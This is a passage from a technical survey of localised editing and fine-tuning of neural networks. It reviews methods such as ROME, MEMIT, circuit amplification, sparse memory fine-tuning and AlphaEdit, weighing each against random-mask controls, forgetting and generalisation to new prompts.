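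Some layers are still better to edit than others. On average, the early and middle layers that Meng and colleagues chose worked well. Editing these layers worked better even for facts whose tracing results pointed elsewhere, so tracing failed as a guide for individual facts. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) also reports that ROME's performance fell only slightly without its localisation step.

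### Why a fact can be restored in one place and changed in another

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Suppose that, after a prompt about the Space Needle, this total includes the score for "Seattle" minus the score for "Paris". Layer 5 adds 6 to this difference, layer 6 adds nothing, and the rest of the network adds −1, so the difference is 5 and the model answers "Seattle".

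Adding noise to the subject removes layer 5's contribution and lowers the total to −1. Restoring layer 5's output brings the total back to 5, while restoring layer 6's output has no effect, so tracing points to layer 5. But editing layer 6 to add −8 for this subject gives a total of −3, and the model answers "Paris". If the activations entering layer 6 are twice as large, each weight there needs only half the change to shift the layer's output by the same amount. Layer 6 is then easier to edit, although it contributed nothing to the original answer.

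In this example, tracing measures what each layer contributes, while an edit's success depends on how easily a change in the weights can shift the layer's output. These are the earlier contribution and sensitivity tests, which can give different results for layers, as they did for the three weights A, B and C. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that many layers could store a given fact and an edit to one layer can override what others have added. They leave this as a hypothesis and note that it would be surprising, because swapping a model's layers usually does great damage.

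An edit can override a fact without removing it, so it can succeed on the original prompt but fail on new ones. In the example, layer 5 still adds 6 to the score for "Seattle" after the edit to layer 6. A prompt that uses layer 5's output without triggering that edit would still produce the old answer.

### Constructive circuit amplification

Hase and colleagues studied single facts that a model completes with a word or two. Constructive circuit amplification applies localisation to reasoning. In that work, Prakash and colleagues compared two ways of finding the decisive token. The prefix method takes the first token where a right and a wrong solution differ, even if it is only a punctuation mark. The branching method is the search that identified "no" as the decisive token in the problem about the absent fourth graders.

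Each pair of solutions gives one training example, made up of the text before the decisive token, a token to encourage and a token to discourage. Prakash and colleagues then learn a mask over the model's components. Every neuron in the feed-forward layers has a mask value between 0 and 1, as does each set of query, key and value weights in the attention heads. (Queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and values determine what it copies.) If a component's output is h and its mask value is m, the model uses (1 + m)h instead, so a value of 1 doubles the output. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the mask, to minimise

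−(score of desired token − score of undesired token) + λ Σm

The last term penalises the sum of the mask values. If λ is 0.005, a component's mask value rises only if raising it from 0 to 1 would widen the gap between the two scores by more than about 0.005 on average, so a larger λ selects fewer components. The researchers tried four values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.01.

Once the mask is fixed, they remove the doubling and train the weights of the selected components, using the gap between the two scores as the loss. They train for 50 steps, each on the whole set of examples, and keep the version that does best on separate validation problems. To test whether the mask matters, they repeat the procedure as a full update, in which any component may change, with the same examples and loss. They don't include a run with randomly chosen components.

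The training, validation and test problems come from the same 100 GSM-Symbolic templates. Each template supplies 26 problems for training, four for validation and 20 for testing, although training used only templates on which the model scored below 80%. The table shows the gains in test accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Branching, with mask | Branching, without mask | Prefix, with mask | Prefix, without mask | LoRA |
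|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.4 | 12.1 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 4.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0.7 |

Finding the decisive token, but not the components, improved accuracy on these problems. With branching, the mask made two models slightly better and the other two slightly worse. The differences were 0.2 to 1.2 points, about as much as results vary between random seeds. The average gain over the four models was 7.2 points with the mask and 7.5 without it. Choosing the token by branching instead of the prefix method had a larger effect, raising the average gain by 4.0 points with the mask and 2.7 without it.

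The mask did considerable harm in one case, where Gemma-2-2B with the prefix method gained 9.1 points without the mask but only 2.9 with it. A plausible reason is that the prefix method often picks harmless differences, so the mask selects components that favour one punctuation mark over another. A full update on the same poor examples can still adjust components that help with arithmetic.

Prakash and colleagues conclude from the small masks that a limited subset of components is primarily responsible for correct reasoning on these problems. The results show that training a small subset is enough, but not that it has to be this subset, because there was no random mask for comparison. The masks are also less sparse than they appear. In Gemma-2-9B, the branching mask covers 0.17% of components, but nearly all components are single neurons, and an attention head has far more weights than a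 neuron. The mask selected an average of 337 sets of query weights (about half of those in the model), 194 sets of key weights, 135 sets of value weights and 649 neurons. Going by the model's published dimensions, that is about 600 million weights, or nearly 7% of the total.

LoRA beat the masked method on two models and did worse on the other two, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of localisation. LoRA trained on the original problems rather than on pairs of decisive tokens, and it had more examples (for Gemma-2-9B, 676 compared with 512). It was also very sensitive to the learning rate. One learning rate raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 80.7% to 85.0%, while the next higher one lowered it to 66.8%. The table gives LoRA's best result out of eight learning rates.

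### Side effects of the masked updates

Prakash and colleagues also tested the updated models on general benchmarks: MMLU, TriviaQA (factual questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). With branching, the largest loss was 0.6 points on TriviaQA, both with and without the mask. Some scores rose, including TriviaQA by 2.0 points in Gemma-2-9B with the mask and TruthfulQA by 2.0 in OLMo-2-7B without it. LoRA's largest loss was 2.0 points, on TruthfulQA in Gemma-2-2B, and it raised TriviaQA scores in all four models. The full update caused so little damage that the mask could have prevented very little.

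The better evidence for the mask comes from the prefix method. In Gemma-2-9B, the masked and full updates raised mathematics scores by almost the same amount (4.1 and 4.2 points), but TriviaQA fell by only 0.4 points with the mask, compared with 4.0 without it. The similar gains in mathematics make this a fair test of forgetting. The mask had no such benefit in the two OLMo models. In Gemma-2-2B, it also reduced the drops in TriviaQA and TruthfulQA scores, but the masked model had learned much less mathematics. Without a random mask for comparison, it is also unclear whether the protection in Gemma-2-9B came from choosing the right components or just from freezing most of the model.

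### Locating the wrong step

Because finding the decisive token helps, training might need to locate errors only in the text and let backpropagation determine which weights change. Intervention Training, which Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *InT*, takes this approach. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-weight language model, one of its own failed solutions to a mathematics problem and a correct reference solution. The model compared the two, identified the first wrong step and wrote a replacement for that step alone. The researchers discarded replacements that contained the final answer.

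They tested the replacements on 334 competition problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They let it continue 32 times from each of several starting points:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| The correct steps before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| The same steps and the original wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
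| The same steps and the replacement step | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same, but with a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |

Removing the wrong step and letting the model try again was hardly better than keeping the step. The improvement came from replacing it with a good step, and most of that improvement depended on the reference solution. Finding the error therefore wasn't enough without information about how to correct it. The experiment didn't test replacing a randomly chosen step, so part of the benefit may come from adding the reference solution's ideas anywhere in the text.

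Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,076 of these corrected excerpts before ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method restricts which text the model learns from but not which weights change. In a smaller comparison on 235 problems, the model solved 202 after training on the replacement and the correct steps before it, and 162 after training on the replacement without those steps. Including the steps after the replacement lowered the number to 111. The researchers suggest that the earlier steps help because a model that hasn't practised them may begin the solution differently and make other mistakes that the replacement doesn't correct. They think that copying the later steps makes the model explore fewer alternatives.

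Intervention Training combined with reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 11.7% to 25.6% on 40 mathematical olympiad problems from IMO-AnswerBench. Most of this gain came from reinforcement learning, which reached 23.5% without the corrected excerpts. On the four benchmarks Yang and colleagues kept out of training, the average score was 34.9 with both methods and 32.0 with reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on the full reference solutions before reinforcement learning gave an average of 21.2, below the original model's 25.1.

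Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of locating the step. Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite each failed solution in full with the help of the reference solution, then trained it on the rewritten version. After reinforcement learning, this model averaged 28.7 on the four benchmarks, 6.2 points less than with Intervention Training. But the two methods also differ in how much of the training text is new. In Intervention Training, the replacement step is typically shorter than 200 tokens in a solution of nearly 7,000, so the model had already written most of the text. Training on text to which the model assigns low probability can disrupt its other behaviour, which may account for part of the gap.

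Locating a faulty step also helps locate the relevant weights. A loss on the whole solution adds up gradients from thousands of positions in the text, many of them unrelated to the mistake. If the loss covers only the decisive token, weights that had no influence on that token get no gradient. Backpropagation therefore already concentrates the update on weights that can affect the choice, which may be why Prakash and colleagues' mask added so little to accuracy.

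### How well do random weights do?

Adewuyi and colleagues found that random masks could match full reinforcement learning. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, had reported a similar result for supervised fine-tuning. They trained OPT models, an older family of language models, on 11 language tasks with 1,000 examples each. The masks covered the query and value matrices in the attention layers, and the researchers searched for the best learning rate for each mask size. The average scores were:

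| Weights trained | OPT, 125 million weights | OPT, 1.3 billion weights | OPT, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

In the largest model, training about 130,000 randomly chosen weights came within a point of training all 13 billion. The smallest random subsets needed learning rates as high as 0.1, which made other methods diverge. Xu and Zhang explain that training only a random subset rules out the solutions closest to the original model, but a large pretrained model has many others further away. They also found that the loss curves less steeply when fewer weights can change, so large steps remain stable.

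If a method selects 0.1% of the weights and training only those matches full training on tasks like these, it has done no better than a random selection would, so the match doesn't show that the method found the right weights. Random masks usually performed poorly in earlier research, and Xu and Zhang attribute their different result to the choice of learning rate. Fu and colleagues found that training the 0.5% of weights with the largest gradients beat training a random 0.5% by 2.6 points. This is still evidence for choosing weights by gradient, but it calls for caution because it depends on both masks having suitable learning rates.

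Training on 1,000 examples is an easy test, and full training did better than random masks when Xu and Zhang used more data. With all 27,300 examples of a reading task, the 1.3-billion-weight model scored 81.2 when they trained all its weights, 80.1 when they trained a random 0.1%, and 72.2 when they trained a random 0.001%. They also tried masks made of whole columns of a weight matrix, which did worse than scattered weights and lost accuracy faster as the masks shrank. Constructive circuit amplification also selects whole components, so the control it lacks is a random choice of heads and neurons, which might do worse than scattered weights. The random-mask tests measured how well the models learned the tasks but didn't check for damage to other abilities.

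### Planting a memory in known weights

All these experiments judge the localisation by how well the correction works, because nobody knows where the fault really is. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built a benchmark, INJ, in which the location is known. They trained a piece of new information into a small set of weights while the rest stayed frozen, then checked how many of those weights a localisation method could find. Their DEL benchmark uses text that a model memorised in its original training. The true location of that text is unknown, so they switched off the neurons that a method selected and measured whether the model forgot the text and kept the rest of what it had learned.

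One of the methods they tested, Hard Concrete, comes from research on pruning (removing unneeded parts of a network). It learns a sparse mask by training, much as Prakash and colleagues do. Another, Integrated Gradients, adds up a neuron's gradient as its activation rises from zero to its actual value, which accounts for larger changes that a single gradient misses. The pruning-based methods did well on both benchmarks, so localisation can work.

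However, *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes that Chang and colleagues also found that removing the located neurons often affected other memorised texts too. The neurons weren't specific to the target text, so a trainer who updated them to remove it would risk changing others. Some later methods look directly for conflicts between forgetting and retaining. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes one of them, CLUE, as separating the parts of a circuit into those to forget, those to retain and those where the two goals conflict.

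A planted memory is also easier to locate than a natural fault. Chang and colleagues confined the new information to a few weights. A method that finds those weights can locate a compact memory, but a reasoning error may not be confined to a few weights. Even a perfect score on INJ wouldn't show that correcting the located weights works better than correcting all of them. Testing that would take a second stage, in which the researcher corrects the planted fault in three ways, by changing the located weights, random weights or all the weights, and compares the results.

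### Does it matter which mechanism the trainer chooses?

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the strongest reply to Hase and colleagues in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that trainers should look for the mechanism that produces the knowledge, whereas methods such as causal tracing select components that affect the output. Earlier research had suggested that language models recall facts in two stages. Feed-forward layers first retrieve stored information about a subject and add it to the running total, and later components extract the part needed to answer the prompt. Both stages affect the answer, so a method that measures only the effect on the output may select components from either.

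Guo and colleagues edited or removed facts by training only the components involved in looking them up. Compared with training components chosen by other methods, this held up better when they reformatted the question or answer, made the old knowledge harder to bring back with further training, and caused fewer side effects. They found this on a set of sports facts and on CounterFact, the dataset that Hase and colleagues used.

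These results fit the example of the running total. If layer 5 looks up "Seattle" and a later component passes it on, changing the later component corrects only the prompts that use that component. On a multiple-choice question, the model might retrieve the same fact by a different route and still give the old answer. Changing the lookup affects every route. This would also explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Hase and colleagues mainly measured success on the edited prompt, where changing a later component works as well as changing the lookup, and their paraphrases stayed close to the original wording. They too found that the choice of layer matters, but causal tracing didn't help them choose it.

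Guo and colleagues' approach depends on knowing how the model recalls facts, which researchers had already studied in detail. For the fourth-grader problem, a trainer would need a similar account of how the model tracks which quantity the question asks for, and would need to know which stage of that process had failed.

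## Does a targeted update leave other abilities intact?

Restricting an update to certain weights might protect the model's other abilities even if locating the fault doesn't improve the correction. The results so far only partly support this. Arachne broke fewer right answers than retraining but also corrected fewer wrong ones, and the mask in constructive circuit amplification clearly protected factual knowledge in only one comparison. A mask controls which weights change, but the effect on the outputs also depends on how far those weights move and on the activations they receive.

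### A small change with large side effects

*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (Majd, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a small classifier that mislabels the input (9, 0). Raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects that label, but the classifier then mislabels (100, 20), which it had labeled correctly before the change.

A single unit can show how correcting one error causes another. Suppose it outputs "yes" when wx₁ − x₂ − 0.1 is above zero, and w is 0.01. When (x₁, x₂) is (9, 0), the total is −0.01, so the unit wrongly outputs "no". Raising w to 0.02 brings the total to 0.08 and corrects the output. But on (100, 1.5), the same change moves the total from −0.6 to 0.4, and a correct "no" becomes a wrong "yes". The total changes by the change in w times x₁, so the side effect on the second input is about eleven times as large as the correction on the first.

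For this reason, Majd and colleagues look for weights that meet the new requirement while also minimising the error on the original training data, rather than relying on small weight changes.

Making the smallest change that corrects an error can still severely damage a network's other abilities. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) compares ways to remove watermarks from a classifier of handwritten digits. The watermarks are images that the classifier was trained to give preset labels. One existing method looks for the smallest change to the last layer's weights that removes those labels. Removing one watermark this way reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 96.8% to 87.5%. Accuracy was 57.1% after removing five watermarks and 4.8% after removing 50, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

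### Limiting the correction to a region of inputs

Fu and Li propose leaving the existing weights unchanged and adding a small patch network that is active only near the faulty input. Their method, REASSURE, works on networks whose neurons pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network computes a linear function as long as the same neurons stay active, so its possible inputs divide into regions with one linear function each. REASSURE identifies the region around the faulty input and finds the smallest linear correction that makes the output meet the requirement throughout that region. A second part of the patch switches the correction off just outside the region.

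In one of their examples, two inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output should never exceed 2, and the network computes

max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

On (0.9, 0.9), the network outputs 1.7 + 0.9 = 2.6, which is too high. REASSURE adds −½x₁ − ½x₂ in the region where both neurons are active, which lowers this output to 1.7. On (0.2, 0.6), the second neuron is inactive, so the patch does not apply and the output remains 0.4.

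Fu and Li's REASSURE removed 100 watermarks while accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 96.8%. They also prove that the patch never turns a correct region into an incorrect one if it switches off steeply enough.

However, each patch corrects few new inputs. It also fixes other faulty inputs in the same linear region, but a large network has an enormous number of regions, and each patch adds more weights. For an image classifier with about 60 million weights, Fu and Li applied the patch to the activations of a late layer instead of the image. Very different images were then no longer guaranteed to keep their outputs, and accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3% after 50 repairs. Another limitation is that many language models, including the Qwen models, use smooth functions that don't divide the inputs into linear regions.

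Retraining with the original data may protect other abilities as well as a targeted update does. A second digit classifier had an accuracy of 98.0% before any repairs. After 50 repairs, its accuracy was 98.5% with REASSURE and 98.7% when Fu and Li retrained it with the original data. It fell to 67.0% with a fine-tuning method that doesn't need those data. The 50 faulty images came from the test set, which explains part of the small gains.

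### Weights that contributed, and weights specific to a fact

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) compares updating all the weights that contributed to an output with updating only those specific to the input. The experiments use a language model with 1.3 billion weights, in which a memory layer replaces one of the 22 feed-forward layers.

A memory layer is a large table of slots, each with a key and a value, which are both lists of weights. The layer turns its input into a query, finds the keys that match it best, and adds up the corresponding values, with closer matches counting more. The table in this model has a million slots, but the layer makes only four lookups per token and reads only 32 slots in each.

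Slots that the layer doesn't read don't affect the output, so they get no gradient. Yet Lin and colleagues found that updating every slot a batch reads still causes forgetting. They suggest that some of these slots help with general functions such as grammar. To find the specific ones, they use TF-IDF, a score that search engines use to find the words that characterise a document. The score for slot i is

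(cᵢ / C) × log((N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1))

Here cᵢ is the number of times the current batch reads the slot, and C is its total number of reads. N is the number of background batches (in this case 1,000, all ordinary pretraining text), and nᵢ is the number of those batches that read the slot at least once.

Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads. It reads slot A 100 times, but 900 of the 1,000 background batches also read slot A, so its TF-IDF score is 0.01 × log(1,001/901), or about 0.001. The batch reads slot B only 40 times, but only ten background batches read it, so its score is 0.004 × log(1,001/11), or about 0.018. Ranking by contribution would put A first, even though B's TF-IDF score is about 17 times higher.

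The trainer updates the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and masks the gradient for the rest. The mask doesn't affect the output, because every slot the layer reads still contributes to it. The trainer selects the slots again for each batch.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, one after another, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions, using F1, a score for how well the words of an answer match the right one. F1 fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the sparse method. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. The percentages are relative to a low starting score of about 0.14 out of 1, judging by runs that barely changed the model.

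The sparse method also forgot less when the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. For this task, the researchers updated 10,000 slots per batch, because a passage contains more information than a single fact.

### Does the choice of slots matter?

Lin and colleagues' ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, are better evidence than the headline figures. Updating every slot that the batch read taught the model about as much as updating only the 500 slots ranked highest by the method, but it caused more forgetting. Updating the 500 slots with the most reads, without taking the background text into account as the method does, also caused more forgetting. When they updated only 50 slots, ranking by reads alone led to both less learning and more forgetting. Both rankings were tested with the same number of slots in the same model, so the number of slots can't explain the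 difference between them.

The model forgot much more when the researchers used TriviaQA itself as the background text, because the score no longer protected slots used for other subjects. Like Fisher information, the score protects only what the trainer includes in the sample.

Lin and colleagues also counted the slots that the layer read both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it, and typically found 100 to 500. They found 169 for the fact that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna, but updating 25 slots was enough for the model to answer the question. Updating a random choice of the slots read for the batch would have been a useful additional control, because the comparison with raw use might partly show that heavily used slots are bad ones to change.

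The main comparison with full fine-tuning and LoRA has two confounds, one of which is the architecture. The sparse method ran on the memory model, which started with higher scores, while full fine-tuning and LoRA ran on an ordinary model. Lin and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on the memory model, and it caused far more forgetting than the sparse method, so a memory layer doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. But the layer was designed to use few weights for each token, so the experiment doesn't show that a trainer could find equally specific weights in an ordinary model.

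The other confound is the optimizer. The sparse method used plain gradient descent, while full fine-tuning and LoRA used AdamW. The researchers report that the sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW, and that switching it to gradient descent reduced forgetting further. They give no figures for the matched comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 11% and 89% is due to the optimizer. Full fine-tuning still performed poorly with gradient descent. At the learning rate where it learned the new facts best, its F1 on them was 0.65, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method, and its F1 on NaturalQuestions was only 0.01.

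### Adding memory to an existing model

Lin and colleagues trained their memory model from scratch. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues instead started with Qwen-2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion weights, and replaced three of its feed-forward layers with memory layers. The replacement damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general conversations before teaching the model anything new.

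The paper compares TF-IDF with a new score based on how much larger a slot's share of the reads is in the current batch than in the background. When the model was trained on TriviaQA, TF-IDF better preserved performance on NaturalQuestions. When it was trained on SimpleQA, another factual question set, the new score gave more stable results. The paper reports these results only in graphs and describes its set-up inconsistently, giving the recovery stage 20,000 examples in one place and 10,000 in another. These results are weak evidence for either score, but they suggest that the best way to choose slots depends on the task.

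A later paper from the same group has more useful controls. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model on 60,000 medical exam questions, using AdamW for every method. Their best version kept the original feed-forward layers and added the memory layers' output to theirs. The table shows results averaged over several random seeds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

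| Method | Medical exam accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory, share-of-reads score | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Sparse memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The sparse method forgot very little, but it learned only about half as much as the others, and almost nothing with TF-IDF. The table doesn't show that the sparse method offers a better trade-off, because each method used a single learning rate and LoRA might also have forgotten little if its training had stopped after a gain of 2.5 points.

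The number of trainable weights doesn't explain the low forgetting. Over the whole run, the sparse method could change about 44 million weights, compared with about nine million for LoRA. But it changed at most 1.4 million per step, and most inputs don't use those memory slots, whereas LoRA's matrices affect every input. The researchers consider this a plausible explanation but acknowledge that they didn't separate it from the effect of first training the new memory layers on 50,000 general responses. That earlier stage matters, because when the memory layers replaced the original ones, accuracy on TriviaQA was only 17.9% to 20.7%, even though the later updates were just as sparse.

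### Damage that builds up over many edits

A side effect too small to notice after one correction can become serious after hundreds. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) used ROME and MEMIT to replace facts one after another in the same model. For ROME, they used four random sets of 1,000 facts.

ROME's edits almost always succeeded at first. But as the number of edits grew, they increasingly changed similar facts about other subjects, the model began to lose earlier edits, and its performance on four language tasks declined. Between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, the model collapsed. It lost nearly all the earlier edits and could no longer do any of the four tasks, and new edits began to fail. GPT-J handled about 1,400 MEMIT edits before a similar collapse, and it lost about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME.

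The collapse under ROME came from a single edit rather than from accumulated changes. When Gupta and colleagues made the same edit in an untouched model, it still disabled the model. On average, these disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. With MEMIT, the edit that preceded the collapse did not disable an untouched model, so accumulated change is a more likely cause. They think the edited layers gradually drift so far from their original weights that the rest of the model can no longer use their output.

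They also fine-tuned the layer that ROME edits, with a limit on how far its weights could move. New edits succeeded about as often as ROME's, but the model forgot earlier ones much faster and retained only a handful at a time. Both methods changed the same layer, so the choice of layer can't explain ROME's advantage. It more likely comes from ROME's formula, which reduces the change along directions that are common in ordinary text.

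*AlphaEdit* (2024) proposes a stricter form of this protection, called a null-space constraint. An edit must have no effect at all on a sample of ordinary inputs, rather than a small effect on average. If the columns of K are the activations that reach the layer on those inputs, the change in the weights must satisfy

ΔW K = 0

In the earlier two-weight example, gradient descent lowers the weights by 0.4 and 0.2 to correct an output that is too high by 1 on the input (2, 1). The same update lowers the output by 0.6 on (1, 1), the ordinary input we want to protect in this example. Lowering the first weight by 1 and raising the second by 1 also corrects the error, but leaves the output on (1, 1) unchanged because the two changes cancel. A mask couldn't provide this protection, since it depends on that cancellation. The total change in the weights is about three times as large as with gradient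 descent.

Each edit leaves the layer's output on the protected inputs unchanged, so damage can't build up there, however many edits the trainer makes. Other inputs aren't protected. On (1, 0), for example, the constrained edit lowers the output by 1, compared with 0.4 for gradient descent. If (1, 0) were also in the protected sample, no edit could both satisfy the constraint and correct the error. Real activations usually vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so in practice a trainer has to treat directions with very little variation as unused. All later edits then have to share those directions.

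### Forgetting as a change in the outputs

Most of these methods try to prevent forgetting by controlling how the weights change. *RL's Razor* argues that forgetting depends on how much training changes the model's outputs on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under different settings, to compare forgetting at the same level of performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely changed the language model's scores on six general benchmarks, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

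To measure how far the outputs moved, they used the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

KL = Σ p₀(y | x) log(p₀(y | x) / p(y | x))

The sum runs over the possible answers y, p₀ is the original model's probability for an answer, and p is the fine-tuned model's. The value is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability.

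Language models are slow to train, so the researchers examined this measure more closely in a small network that had learned two tasks, recognising items of clothing and telling even digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For an image of a 4, any even digit counted as correct, so the network could be right in many different ways.

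Suppose the original network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2. If fine-tuning keeps these probabilities, the KL divergence is zero. If it moves the network to 0.96 for "0" and 0.01 for each of the other four, the divergence is about 2.1, although the network is right every time in both cases. The supervised labels in one of the experiments push the network this way because they assign "0" to every even digit. Reinforcement learning rewards any even digit, so the reward does not favor "0".

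The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained in the small network:

| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 96% |
| KL divergence with the two models swapped | 93% |
| Squared change in the weights, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Absolute change in activations | 52% |
| Absolute change in the weights | 34% |

The researchers also tested the idea by changing the labels. For each image, they found the probabilities closest to the original network's that would always give a right answer, and drew the supervised labels from those. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed only the labels and kept the training method the same.

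In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise because the fitted curve's errors average zero. But errors normally average zero in any least-squares fit, so this doesn't rule out other influences, such as which weights changed. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet explain why larger shifts on a new task disrupt old abilities.

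### What would separate the two explanations?

Shenfeld and colleagues reject sparse updates as an explanation because the unchanged weights in their reinforcement learning runs were an effect of rounding. They didn't test updates that deliberately freeze weights, so their results don't conflict with those of Lin and colleagues.

The overlap formula suggests how both explanations could be right. To a first approximation, the KL divergence on the new task depends on how much the update changes the outputs on the training prompts, and forgetting depends on how much of that change carries over to other prompts. If every weight can change, the share that carries over may be similar from run to run, so the KL divergence would predict forgetting well. A random mask should leave that share roughly the same, but a well-chosen mask should lower it, so the model would forget less at the same KL divergence.

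A researcher could test this by updating all the weights, a random subset or the located weights in one ordinary model over a range of learning rates, then plotting forgetting against KL divergence for runs that perform equally well on the new task. If all the runs fall on one curve, restricting the update helps only by keeping the outputs close to the original model's, and a full update with a penalty on KL divergence should do just as well. If the runs with located weights fall below the curve and those with random weights don't, choosing the located weights reduces forgetting beyond the effect of keeping the outputs close.

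The test would be quicker to run with sparse memory fine-tuning. Models whose memory slots are ranked by TF-IDF learn about as well as models whose slots are ranked by raw use, but the two forget different amounts. Lin and colleagues don't report how far each model's outputs moved on the new facts. If they moved equally far, KL divergence couldn't explain the difference in forgetting.

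## Does the correction hold on new prompts in practice?

New prompts can resemble the training examples closely or hardly at all, so a claim that a correction generalises means little until we know how the new prompts differ from those examples.

| How the new prompt differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A trainer changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, then asks "Who heads the British government?" |
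| Same template, new values | A trainer corrects the problem about 67 fourth graders, then tries one about 84 fifth graders |
| Consequence of the corrected fact | "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" |
| Same kind of mistake, another subject | A chemistry problem in which the model again loses track of a quantity |
| Different setting or kind of data | A trainer corrects an image classifier on sharp photographs, then tests it on blurred ones |

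The list is only roughly in order of difficulty, since a slight blur may be easier to handle than an obscure consequence. Two earlier results belong near the top of the list. Constructive circuit amplification improved accuracy on new problems from familiar templates, and Arachne's patch worked on new photographs of cats that the classifier mistook for dogs. Tests of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge after a correction to arithmetic, don't belong on the list, because they measure forgetting.

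### Paraphrases and realistic questions

Most studies of fact editing test paraphrases, and many report success rates close to 100% on the edited prompt itself. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether those rates hold in ordinary use. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions drawn from three existing sets, and used editing methods to correct each model's wrong answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-weight model, six editing methods corrected only 38.5% of the errors on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

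The usual tests make the task easier. They feed the correct answer back to the model token by token, so one wrong token can't lead to another. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer and give credit for partial matches. Yang and colleagues removed these advantages from tests of Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is ordinary fine-tuning of weights that methods such as ROME had identified as a good place to edit.

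| Test condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The largest drop came from letting the model decide when to stop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". That is a failure for someone using the model, but it has more to do with learning how to end an answer than with recognising a new question.

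The methods rank differently on actual paraphrases. Under the realistic test, averaged over three models, FT-M corrected 57.8% of the original questions and 54.6% of their paraphrases. A refined version of ROME did better on the original questions (61.0%) but worse on the paraphrases (47.2%). FT-M trains weights that this line of research had already identified, so its better carry-over to paraphrases probably depends more on how it changes those weights than on where they are.

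The gap between the methods widened after 1,000 consecutive edits. With FT-M, 40.5% of answers to the edited questions were still correct, compared with an average of about 3% for the other methods. But FT-M also did severe damage. After the edits, Llama-3-8B could answer only 0.4% of a set of unrelated questions.

### Plain fine-tuning, done in the usual order

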